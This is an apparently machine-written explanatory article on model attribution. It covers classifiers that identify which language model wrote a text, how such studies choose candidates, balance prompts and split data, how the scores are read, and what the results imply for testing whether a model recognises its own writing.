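# Classifiers that identify which language model wrote a text, and what they imply for models' self-recognition

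## What it means to identify the model behind a text

Model attribution is the task of deciding which language model wrote a given text. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Each model has habits, such as overusing certain words, opening answers in a particular way, or using more or fewer bullet points than other models. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new items into classes, can pick up these habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one that told the answers of five commercial assistants apart with 97.1% accuracy.

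An investigator who finds a batch of fake news articles may need to know which model produced them, and a researcher may want to estimate how much the public uses each model without relying on company figures. Attribution also helps in studying whether a model can recognize its own writing, because interpreting the results requires first knowing whether that writing is recognizable at all.

### Where the differences come from

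A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives a probability for a whole text:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

A model defines a probability distribution over texts, and each answer is one draw from it. If two models had exactly the same distribution, no classifier could do better than chance at telling their texts apart. Sun and colleagues build their method on the premise that the further a classifier's accuracy rises above chance, the more the distributions differ.

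Pretraining shapes the distribution first, as the developer adjusts the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, took six models of similar size that had only been pretrained and trained a classifier to identify which one wrote a text. It was right 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. Some of the clues were artifacts of the training data, such as the string "XXXX", which web pages use to mask telephone numbers and which pointed to a model called Sarashina2. The researchers then trained their own models on identical data and varied only the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training texts. The classifier still picked the right one of three models 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.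 This signal is faint, and detecting it took a million sample texts per model.

Post-training changes the distribution much more, because it turns a raw model, which continues a text, into an assistant, which answers it. Sun and colleagues distinguished the raw and assistant versions of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 96.8% accuracy. The last influence is sampling, the rule by which software picks each token from the model's probabilities, and it leaves little trace. A setting called temperature, for instance, controls how often the software passes over the most likely token. When Sun and colleagues compared four sampling methods on a single model, the best accuracy for any pair was 59.6%, and for most pairs it was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

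Two models answering the same question use words with different frequencies, as Smith (2025) also reports in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*. Even common words differ in frequency. In Sun and colleagues' data, Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four assistants did.

Small differences in word frequency add up quickly. Suppose a common word makes up 3% of one model's words and 2% of another's. A 300-word answer that contains it nine times is then about twice as likely to have come from the first model. Ten such words, if they varied independently, would raise the odds above 700 to 1. Real words do not vary independently, so the evidence grows more slowly, but a few hundred words can still be enough to identify the model.

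### Detection, watermarking and probing

Attribution is easy to confuse with related tasks, the closest of which is detection, or deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a text. *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (Uchendu, Le and colleagues, 2020) covers both, along with the task of deciding whether two texts share an author. Attribution studies often include "human" as a possible author, so an attribution classifier can also serve as a detector, but a detector cannot identify which model wrote a text.

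Watermarking deliberately adds a detectable mark to text as the model generates it. *From Text to Source* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2023) describes and uses a well-known scheme that divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list at each step and makes green tokens somewhat likelier. Anyone who can reconstruct the lists can detect the mark by checking for a surplus of green tokens. This requires the cooperation of the model's operator. Attribution relies on habits that nobody deliberately added, which Suzuki and colleagues call natural fingerprints.

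The distinction between detecting a watermark and classifying text is less sharp in practice than in principle. Antoun and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to tell watermarked from unwatermarked text without giving it the watermark's lists, and it reached 82.3% accuracy (guessing gives 50%). An ordinary classifier can therefore use a watermark as one more cue.

In active probing, the tester chooses questions, sends them to a live model and studies the replies. Sun and colleagues mention one example, in which Gao, Liang and Guestrin ran statistical tests on sets of outputs to check whether an online service was running the model it claimed to run. The tester can ask as many questions as the budget allows and pick the ones on which models disagree most. In attribution, there is only a finished text, often with no record of the prompt, and no way to ask for another.

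### Candidates and levels of answer

Every attribution test has a candidate set, the list of models the classifier chooses from. In a closed-set test the true author is always on the list, while in an open-set test it may not be, so the classifier needs a way to answer "none of these". Without one, a classifier trained on five models will assign a text from a sixth to one of the five, sometimes with high confidence. Most real cases are open-set, because new models appear constantly, yet most benchmarks are closed. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists five earlier collections of machine-written text, none of which tests a classifier on models absent from its training. Its own collection does, by holding out each of ten models in turn.

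A classifier can also name the source more or less specifically, as the laboratory, the family (a line of models from one laboratory, such as Claude) or the version (one release within the family). Specific answers are harder to get right. Antoun and colleagues tried to name the exact source among 44 labels and reached an F1 score of 17.7%, where guessing would give roughly 2%. With the labels grouped into 12 families, the score rose to 37%. Most errors in the 44-label test confused models within a family, typically ones of neighbouring size. Their classifier had only 800 training texts per model, none longer than 256 tokens, so these scores are a poor guide to what a classifier trained on more and longer texts could do. The pattern of errors will probably hold up better than the scores. Sun and colleagues had more data and met the same difficulty. Their classifier put answers from four sizes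 of Qwen model in the right class 59.8% of the time, far below its results across families.

### How to read a score

Accuracy is the share of texts to which the classifier gives the right label. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing: 1/m for m equally common candidates, so 20% for five. Chance-corrected accuracy puts tests of different sizes on one scale:

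chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

If we rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1, the 97.1% on five assistants becomes 0.96, the 85.0% on six pretrained models becomes 0.82, and the 46.1% on three models with different seeds becomes 0.19.

A single accuracy figure can hide poor performance on one model. Suppose five models, A to E, each contribute 200 texts, and D and E are two versions from the same family. The classifier labels every text from A, B and C correctly. It labels 180 of D's texts correctly and the other 20 as E, but it labels only 60 of E's texts correctly and the other 140 as D. In total, 840 of 1,000 labels are correct, so accuracy is 84% and chance-corrected accuracy is 0.80, yet the classifier identifies only 30% of E's texts. If the task were to identify the family that wrote each text, the same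 labels would score 100%.

Precision and recall show the classifier's trouble with E. Precision is the share of texts labelled E that E wrote, here 60 of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of E's texts that the classifier found, here 60 of 200, or 0.30. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either one is low. F1 is 0.43 for E, 0.69 for D, and 1 for A, B and C. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, here 0.82.

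Macro-F1 and accuracy are usually close when classes are of equal size, but they diverge when one author dominates. If A had written 960 of the 1,000 texts and the others ten each, a classifier that always answered "A" would have an accuracy of 96% and a macro-F1 of about 0.20. The 1/m chance level is also a poor baseline here, because this classifier's accuracy is far above it. Antoun and colleagues report F1 because their classes were uneven.

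### From word lengths to neural text

The idea that counting can identify an author is much older than computers. In 1887 the American physicist Thomas Mendenhall counted how many words of each length occur in each thousand words of a text. He plotted the counts as a curve and proposed that each writer has a characteristic curve.

The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace gave the field its classic case in 1963. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both had claims to twelve of the *Federalist Papers*, the essays of 1787 and 1788 that urged Americans to ratify the Constitution. Mosteller and Wallace compared the rates of small words such as "upon", which Hamilton used often and Madison hardly at all, and concluded that Madison wrote the disputed essays. Iakovlev and Littvay (2026), in *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, explain why such words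 work: they occur everywhere, depend little on the topic, and are hard for a writer to regulate. (Their own one-line history credits the essays to Hamilton, which is a slip.)

For more than a century, the candidates in authorship attribution were people. Manjavacas and colleagues studied the style of machine-generated text in 2017, and in July 2020 Tay, Bahri and colleagues reported in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models* that text alone can reveal which variant of a model produced it. Later that year, Uchendu and colleagues posed the attribution problem in its present form. They collected 1,066 news articles, mostly on politics, and gave the headlines to eight text generators, asking each for 500 words. The best classifier was a random forest trained on counts of linguistic features. It takes a vote among many decision trees, and it averaged an F1 of 0.90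 over the nine authors (the human writers and the eight generators), beating every neural network in the comparison.

That figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because some of the score reflects differences in text length. Word count was among the most useful features, and the generators did not keep to 500 words. CTRL averaged 530 and GPT-2 only 199. Topic does not explain the score, because a classifier that relied mainly on the articles' subject matter scored only 0.38.

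A year later the same group ran a larger test. Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *TURINGBENCH*, gave 10,000 headlines to 19 generators and, after cleaning, kept 168,612 articles under 20 labels. They put all articles generated from one headline into the same portion of the data, so that a classifier could not benefit from having seen the story in training. This time neural networks did best, led by a fine-tuned encoder, a network that turns text into numbers and that the researchers trained further to output the author's label. It was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, and scored 0.81 after correction for chance. A random forest using an established set of style features got 49.4%. Some labels were versions of the same model, with five releases of GPT-2 and three sizes of a news generator called GROVER, which made the task harder than telling apart 19 unrelated models.

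Human readers did far worse on the simpler-sounding task of picking out machine-written articles. The same team tested paid crowd workers, who averaged 53.5% in one version of the test and 51.3% in another, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Why self-recognition needs a yardstick

Classifiers found a signal in the articles that the crowd workers missed. A model could likewise miss a signal when tested for self-recognition, the ability to tell that a text is its own output. An experimenter might show a model a paragraph and ask whether the model wrote it, or show two paragraphs and ask which is the model's own. If the model does no better than guessing, the score alone cannot explain why. The text may contain nothing that marks it as this model's work, in which case no reader could have succeeded. Or it may contain such marks, but the model never learned what its own writing looks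 like or cannot apply that knowledge to the question.

A model may fail to recognize its own text because the text carries no identifying signal, or because the model fails to use the signal that is there. If an outside classifier can identify the author of the same texts, the second explanation is right.

Although a classifier's success shows that a model's text is distinguishable, its failure may only mean that the classifier is weak. In the 2020 experiments, one type of neural network reached an F1 of only 0.63 when separating articles by a generator called FAIR from human ones, but 0.995 when picking out FAIR's articles among all nine authors. The articles came from the same collection, and only the question and the training set had changed. The first result alone would have suggested that FAIR's text was hard to tell from human prose.

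Comparing the two scores also requires correcting for chance. Chance level is 50% for a yes-or-no question about authorship if half the texts are the model's own, and 20% for a choice among five authors. A model that is right 60% of the time on the first and a classifier that is right 36% of the time on the second therefore both have a chance-corrected score of 0.20. The classifier of Sun and colleagues also learned from 10,000 labelled texts per model, whereas a model simply asked whether it wrote something has no labelled examples, so part of any gap between them may come from training.

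## Choosing the candidate models and generating comparable texts

A classifier's score measures authorship only if the texts differ in little besides who wrote them. If one model wrote only about cooking and another only about law, a classifier could separate their texts by subject without learning how either model writes. Researchers rule out such shortcuts when they collect the data. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 texts from each model, trained on 10,000 of them and tested on the other 1,000. Their method is a baseline in *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

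### Deciding who counts as an author

The first step is to choose the candidate models, which depends on what counts as one author. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) covers 34 models from 11 laboratories and scores each answer on the laboratory (for example, Anthropic), the family (Claude Opus) and the exact model (Claude Opus 5.5). Ko and colleagues use "family" more broadly, treating all Claude models as one author and doing the same for GPT, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. A classifier that mistakes Claude Haiku for Claude Opus therefore gets the family right under Ko and colleagues' definition but wrong under the narrower one.

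Researchers must also choose which model represents each family. If they choose after seeing the results, they could pick the models that are easiest to separate. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a fixed rule. The study collected texts from 19 models in eight families, and for comparisons across families it used the newest release in each, or the largest model if that release included several.

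Sun and colleagues compared models only within groups of the same kind, which makes it harder for a classifier to separate them by ability instead of style. The first group consisted of five commercial assistants, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The second consisted of four instruction-tuned open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The third consisted of the base versions of those four, before post-training.

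A company can change the model behind a product name, so Sun and colleagues requested a stable version of each assistant and collected all the answers between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Modarres and colleagues caution that text from an online service may carry traces of the software that runs the model as well as of the model.

### Giving every model the same prompts

Researchers give every candidate model the same prompts so that a classifier cannot identify the author by subject matter. Sun and colleagues took the prompts for their assistants and instruction-tuned models from UltraChat, a public collection of instructions and dialogues. Ko and colleagues started from human texts and used the information attached to each one, such as a news article's headline, to prompt all five model families.

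Filtering the answers afterwards can undo this balance. Ko and colleagues kept only texts of suitable length, aiming for 90 to 220 words. If one model's product reviews often ran too long, the filter would remove many of them, and a classifier could learn that a review probably came from another model. Ko and colleagues prevented this by keeping a prompt only if the answers from all five families passed the filter.

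The prompts also need to leave the models some freedom. A request to rewrite a supplied passage fixes most of the content, so the model's habits have little room to show. Modarres and colleagues mostly used open-ended prompts, and about 95% of the answers were longer than 50 words. They drew 200 prompts from each of four sets so that the results would not depend on one collection. They designed one set themselves, using a language model to draft the prompts and people to review them, partly because a model may have memorized answers to well-known benchmark questions.

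### Fixing temperature and length

Sampling settings should also be held constant, even though they leave only a faint trace. When Sun and colleagues compared four sampling methods on one model, only greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, stood out. Accuracy at telling apart any two of the other three methods, which draw tokens at random, was between 50.0% and 52.1%. Accuracy at telling apart five temperatures from 0 to 1 was 37.9%, compared with 20% for guessing.

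If one candidate always ran at temperature 0 and the others at 1, part of the classifier's accuracy would come from that difference. Modarres and colleagues ran every model at temperature 1.0 and a "top-p" of 0.9, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Sun and colleagues left the five assistants on their default settings, which may differ between companies. Some of the 97.1% could therefore reflect settings, though probably not much.

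Length needs to be controlled because word count was among the most useful clues in the 2020 news experiments. Ko and colleagues limited the number of words, while Modarres and colleagues capped each answer at 2,048 tokens. Sun and colleagues did not limit how much the models wrote but gave the classifier only the first 512 tokens. How strict to be depends on the purpose. An investigator may want to use a model's tendency to write long answers, but that tendency doesn't help identify the source of a single paragraph. Sun and colleagues' result did not depend mainly on length, since asking the four instruction-tuned models for one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

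### Collecting enough texts

The number of texts needed depends on how different the candidates are. With only ten training samples, Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the right instruction-tuned model 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four. Accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 samples. For models that had only been pretrained, Suzuki and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising from 1,000 texts per model to a million.

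The size of the test set determines how precise the score is. Sun and colleagues tested their five-assistant classifier on 5,000 texts, which gives an accuracy of 97.1% a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Modarres and colleagues had 799 prompts after removing a near-duplicate, so their comparisons of two models rested on 1,598 texts. At an accuracy near 60%, the margin is then about 2.4 points either way, and a difference of one or two points between two pairs of models means little. (Both margins are 95% intervals that treat the texts as independent, which answers to the same prompt are not quite.)

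### Splitting the data by prompt

The last step is to split the texts into training and test sets. The simplest way is to assign each text at random, but this can put answers to the same prompt in both sets.

Suppose researchers ask each model ten times to recommend a novel, and one model nearly always recommends *Middlemarch*. If a random split puts eight of its answers in the training set and two in the test set, the classifier can label those two correctly just by associating *Middlemarch* with that model. That association will not help it with a text about tax law, so the test score would overstate how well the classifier recognizes the model's writing.

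The effect is weaker, and can reverse, when each model answers each prompt only once. The training answers to the same prompt as a test answer then all come from other models, so matching answers by content pushes the classifier toward the wrong author. Either way, the score depends on what the classifier learned about the prompts as well as what it learned about the authors.

The remedy is to split the prompts between the training and test sets and put each text in the same set as its prompt, as Uchendu and colleagues did with their headlines in 2021. *READER* (2026) does this with 500 prompts and 100 possible sources. It divides the prompts into five groups, trains on the 40,000 responses to 400 prompts, tests on the 10,000 responses to the other 100, and repeats this until every group has served as the test set once. Modarres and colleagues use the same five-part scheme, and *Can Multi-Agent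 LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), in which models analyse political statements, splits by statement.

The same problem arises when researchers cut long documents into pieces. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship in Romanian texts, assigns each whole text to training or testing before cutting it up, so that fragments of one text don't appear in both sets.

Separating training prompts from test prompts does not help if two of them are nearly the same. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) points out that, in tests on human authors, supposedly new topics can still share people, places and keywords with the training topics. Before splitting their texts at random, Suzuki and colleagues used a program that compares meanings to remove near-duplicates, about 0.1% of the data.

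A careless split inflates scores more on some tasks than on others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measures this effect for the detection of false statements by language models, using a set with several questions about each person. On one test, performance was 0.908 when the researchers kept all questions about a person on the same side of the split and 0.917 when they split the questions at random, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is small, but it could be larger with a classifier that can memorize more or a dataset with many answers per prompt.

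A two-way split also leaves no spare texts for choosing the classifier's settings. If researchers try several settings and keep the one with the best test score, that score will be slightly too high. Many studies therefore set aside a third portion, the validation set, for these choices and use the test set only once.

### What the reference design found

With this procedure, Sun and colleagues classified texts from the five assistants with 97.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 96.3% for the four instruction-tuned models and 87.3% for their base versions, compared with 25% for guessing in both cases. The error rate was thus more than three times as high for the base models.

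This is probably because post-training gives each model additional habits. A base model's style varies with the text it continues, whereas an assistant has learned one manner of answering from the examples and feedback its developers chose. Research comparing human and machine writing supports this. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, found that models tuned for chat are easier to detect than standard ones. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which compares models' style with that of human writers, a base version of Llama 3.1 performed best overall.

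The nine-point gap is still a poor measure of what post-training adds, because some of it may come from differences in prompts and decoding settings. The instruction-tuned models answered UltraChat prompts with greedy decoding, while the base models continued passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, at a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty.

Most of the gap also comes from one pair of models, Llama and Qwen. Sun and colleagues tested every pair separately, and accuracy for this pair was 97.8% for the tuned models and 81.7% for the base models. For the other five pairs, accuracy was at most 1.6 points lower for the base models than for the tuned models. This suggests that post-training makes the most difference when two models are similar after pretraining.

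Most pairs of models are quite different after pretraining, partly because they trained on different data. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a classifier trained to tell three collections of web text apart. It was 89.8% accurate on the collections themselves and 89.2% accurate on text from base models that had each trained on one of them, so the models had reproduced the peculiarities of their data almost in full.

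### Accuracy depends on how closely the candidates are related

The three headline figures all come from models made by different companies. The same method does much worse within one family, scoring 59.8% on four sizes of Qwen2.5. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions were the hardest pair to separate, at 63.1%. The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, was the easiest to distinguish from the others, at 83.4% to 85.5%.

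Suzuki and colleagues found a similar drop with tighter controls. They trained models of three sizes on identical data, and their classifier identified which model wrote a text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the models differed only in learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the classifier was right 49.4% of the time.

Modarres and colleagues carried out the most systematic comparison of this kind. Their classifier combined four types of evidence: layout, grammatical style, word choice and a numerical summary of meaning. It identified the right family among eight 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Sun and colleagues' scores were higher, partly because they had fewer candidates, a more complex classifier and more than the roughly 640 training texts per model that Modarres and colleagues used. With about 30,000 texts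 per family, Sun and colleagues' method reached 99.6% on Ko and colleagues' five families.

The same approach gave very different results for pairs of related models, where guessing gives 50%:

| Pair | Relation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | Same release, different sizes | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Same size, different releases | 66.4% |
| Two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash | Same model line | 66.7% |
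| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Different generations | 72.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Same company, different lines | 82.9% |
| Two releases of Mistral Small | Same model line | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | Teacher and student | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | Teacher and student | 77.9% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | Teacher and student | 99.6% |

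The six possible Llama pairs ranged from 61.4% to 72.1%. An appendix to the paper repeats these comparisons and gives a range of 62.1% to 70.7%, so small differences between pairs are not reliable. It is clearer that a change of generation usually made models easier to tell apart than a change of size did. But models in the same family are not reliably similar, since two releases of Mistral Small were far easier to tell apart than two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

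In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. All three students in the table were easier to tell from their teachers than any two Llama models were from each other, although we might expect a student to write like its teacher. The Mistral pair was almost perfectly separable.

Students still resemble their teachers. Ko and colleagues trained a classifier on texts from GPT, Claude and Gemini and applied it to six models, each distilled from one of those families. It assigned between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to the correct teacher. The two studies tested different things, since a student can be closer to its teacher than to the other families and still differ from the teacher enough for a classifier to separate them.

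In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the data used for such training shaped a model's style more than the choice of base model did. When they tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

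The closest relatives that Modarres and colleagues tested were variants of a single model. They made them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small update to add to them. They could then scale the update to any strength α between 0 and 1:

weights = original weights + α × update

They adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to two collections of maths problems, using 1,200 examples each time, and gave the same general prompts as before to variants at seven strengths of adaptation. Accuracy at telling a variant from its original averaged 58% to 60% for Llama and 68% to 70% for Qwen, depending on the type of evidence. These averages include very weak updates, and accuracy rose with strength. Variants at neighbouring strengths were much harder to tell apart, with accuracy of 51% to 53% for Llama, barely above guessing, and 55% to 57%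 for Qwen.

### Why an accuracy needs its candidate set

Since accuracy depends so heavily on the candidates, no figure means anything without the list of models behind it. One number from Sun and colleagues shows this well. Their classifier scored 59.8% on four sizes of Qwen2.5, and also 59.8% on the two models tuned on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Chance correction separates the two results. Here they are with the eight-family result of Modarres and colleagues:

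- Eight families: (0.814 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.79
- Four sizes of Qwen2.5: (0.598 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.46
- Two models tuned on the same data: (0.598 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.20

An accuracy of 59.8% is far above chance with four candidates (25%) but only a little above chance with two (50%), so the identical accuracies reflect quite different amounts of signal.

The correction accounts for the number of candidates but not for how similar they are. On the corrected scale, Modarres and colleagues' classifier scored 0.79 across eight families and between 0.23 and 0.44 on pairs of Llama models. Both tests used the same prompts, types of evidence and training method, and differed only in the candidates.

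## Building the classifier

For a given set of candidate models and texts, accuracy depends on how the classifier works. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of five assistants, a classifier that counted only words and word pairs was right 85.5% of the time, while their fine-tuned neural network was right 97.1%.

Every attribution classifier turns a text into numbers and uses them to score each candidate model. The numbers can be word counts, the output of a neural network trained to identify the author, the text's position in a space where texts by the same model lie close together, or the probability that a language model assigns to the text.

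### Counting words and characters

A counting classifier starts from n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or characters. "Such as" is a word 2-gram, and "ing" is a character 3-gram.

A single phrase can be strong evidence of which model wrote a text. Suppose, with invented figures, that "worth noting" appears in 6% of model A's answers and 1% of model B's, and that before reading an answer we think each model equally likely to have written it. If the answer contains the phrase, the odds are 6 to 1 that A wrote it, a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. Suppose a second phrase appears in 12% of A's answers and 4% of B's, and that the two phrases occur independently within each model's answers. If an answer contains both, the odds that A wrote it are 6 × 3 = 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

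Most answers contain neither phrase, and a missing phrase is weak evidence. The absence of "worth noting" multiplies the odds of A by 0.94/0.99, which lowers the probability of A only from 50% to 49%. A classifier therefore needs thousands of phrases, so that nearly every answer contains some of them.

Logistic regression is the standard way to combine them. It adds up the evidence as logarithms:

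log-odds of A over B = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a number describing the text, such as 1 if a phrase is present and 0 if not. Each w is the weight of that phrase, and b is a constant. In the example, the weights are 1.84 and 1.19, and b is −0.14, which accounts for the slight evidence that missing phrases give for B. An answer with both phrases scores 2.89, the natural logarithm of 18. With more than two candidates, each candidate k has its own weights and score s_k, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

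P(k) = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + …)

Training adjusts all the weights together to make the probabilities of the true authors as high as possible. This matters because phrases are rarely independent. Sun and colleagues found that the phrases typical of Google's Gemma model include "let me" and "know if", which often occur together in "let me know if". If each were six times as common in Gemma's answers as in another model's, and they always appeared together, multiplying the ratios would give odds of 36 to 1 when the correct odds are 6 to 1. Logistic regression avoids most of this double counting by splitting the weight between the two phrases.

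Researchers usually don't feed in raw counts. They first apply TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives more weight to phrases that occur in few texts:

TF-IDF = (times the phrase occurs in this text) × ln(number of texts / number of texts containing the phrase)

In a collection of 10,000 answers, a phrase found in 100 of them has a second factor of ln(100) = 4.6, so an answer that uses it twice gets a value of 9.2. A word found in every answer gets ln(1) = 0 and would be ignored, which would hurt attribution because models also differ in how often they use "the" and "and". Widely used software therefore adds 1 to the logarithm so that common words still count.

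Sun and colleagues trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF scores for single words and word pairs. This is the classifier that reached 85.5% on the assistants, and it reached 83.7% on the four instruction-tuned models. Their neural network scored 95.1% and 93.8% when they removed punctuation and formatting, so the word-based classifier made about three times as many errors. Modarres and colleagues also counted sequences of three to five characters, which capture word endings and punctuation. On their eight families, word and character counts alone gave 80.1%. Adding layout, grammar and a numerical summary of meaning raised this only to the 81.4% reported above. A small neural network on the same inputs was not consistently better than logistic regression.

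The main strength of this method is that anyone can read the weights. In Sun and colleagues' classifier, the largest weights linked "certainly" and "overall" to ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" to Claude. A researcher can spot a phrase that reflects the prompts instead of the model and remove it.

### Burrows' Delta

Logistic regression needs many labelled texts. Burrows' Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002 for human authors, needs only a profile of each candidate. It uses the most frequent words, often a hundred or more, and measures how far a text's rates are from each candidate's. To keep the commonest words from dominating, it first expresses every rate as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the whole collection:

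z = (rate in the text − average rate) / standard deviation

Delta(text, candidate) = average over the words of |z in the text − z for the candidate|

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the likeliest author. Here is an example with three words and invented rates, in percent of all words:

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
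| and | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| of | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

The z-scores of the disputed text are −1.6, −0.5 and −1.0. Model A's are −2.0, −1.0 and −1.0, so its Delta is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.3. Model B's are 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0, so its Delta is 1.8. The method attributes the text to A.

Delta works best on long texts. A 300-word answer by a model that uses "the" 5% of the time should contain about 15 of them, but chance would typically move that number by about four, or 1.3 percentage points. This is nearly as large as the gap between A and B in the table. For short answers, pooling many texts known to share an author helps.

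### Ensembles of decision trees

Logistic regression adds up the evidence from each feature separately, so it cannot learn that a phrase points to one model in a text full of bullet points and to another in plain prose unless researchers add that combination as a feature. Decision trees can learn such combinations because the test at each branch depends on the results of earlier tests. A single tree tends to memorize its training texts, so researchers combine many. The 2020 news experiments used a random forest, in which each tree is trained separately. McGovern and colleagues used gradient boosting, in which each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

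The trees used sequences of two to four words, three to five characters, and two to four parts of speech. A part-of-speech sequence, such as "article, adjective, noun", records grammar without the words, so it depends less on the topic. On one collection of human, ChatGPT and Flan-T5 texts, the classifier separated the three sources with an average F1 of 0.94. On another, with human, ChatGPT and Claude texts, the average was 0.91.

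These tests had only three possible authors and texts of roughly 300 to 500 words, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the classifier would do with more candidates or shorter texts. McGovern and colleagues also found that logistic regression did about as well as the trees in their early experiments. Most of the signal in word and grammar counts therefore seems to be additive, and an ensemble's extra complexity helps little.

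### Fine-tuning an encoder

Counts lose most information about word order and don't capture the similarity between phrases such as "certainly" and "of course". An encoder keeps more of this information in its output, a list of numbers called an embedding.

General-purpose embeddings are a weak basis for attribution. Modarres and colleagues trained a logistic regression on embeddings from a ready-made OpenAI encoder and identified the correct model family 66.0% of the time, compared with 80.1% using word and character counts. This is probably because such encoders mainly represent what a text is about, and all the candidate models answered the same prompts.

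Researchers can get more out of an unchanged network by choosing which of its internal activations to use. In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) ran human-written and machine-written texts through a frozen language model and found the direction at each layer that best separated the two groups. They then measured how closely a new text's activations aligned with each direction and passed these scores to a logistic regression. F1 was between 0.988 and 1 on one benchmark when training and test texts came from the same sources. However, telling human from machine text is easier than telling several models apart.

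Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself, so that its numbers reflect the author. Sun and colleagues' procedure is typical:

1. The encoder reads the first 512 tokens of an answer and produces a list of numbers for each token. For most encoders, the researchers average these lists into one embedding.
2. A classification head turns the embedding into a score for each candidate. The head is a single layer of weights with the same form as logistic regression, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities.
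3. The training program computes the loss, −ln P(true author). The loss is 0.11 if the classifier gave the true author a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%.
4. The program adjusts the head and the encoder slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next batch of answers. Sun and colleagues went through the training set three times, eight answers at a time.

Adjusting every weight of a large encoder takes a lot of memory, so Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their largest one with LoRA. The update that LoRA trains is small because it is the product of two thin matrices:

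new weights = W + scale × B × A

If W has 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, it holds about 12.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which Sun and colleagues used, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold about 115,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training adjusts only A, B and the head.

### Which encoder, and how much data

Sun and colleagues compared five encoders on the same answers. Four date from 2018 to 2020. The fifth was built with LLM2vec (2024), a method that converts a large language model into an encoder.

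| Candidates | ELMo | BERT | T5 | GPT-2 | LLM2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five assistants | 90.8% | 91.1% | 90.5% | 92.1% | 97.1% |
| Four instruction-tuned models | 91.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Four base models | 69.8% | 66.0% | 67.9% | 80.2% | 87.3% |

On the assistants, the older encoders scored within two points of each other, and even the weakest beat the word-counting classifier. LLM2vec made fewer than half as many errors as the next-best encoder. The choice of encoder mattered most for base models, where the best and worst were 21 points apart. This fits the earlier finding that base models are harder to tell apart. A weak encoder can miss faint differences, so a low score on similar models may be due to the encoder as much as to the models' similarity.

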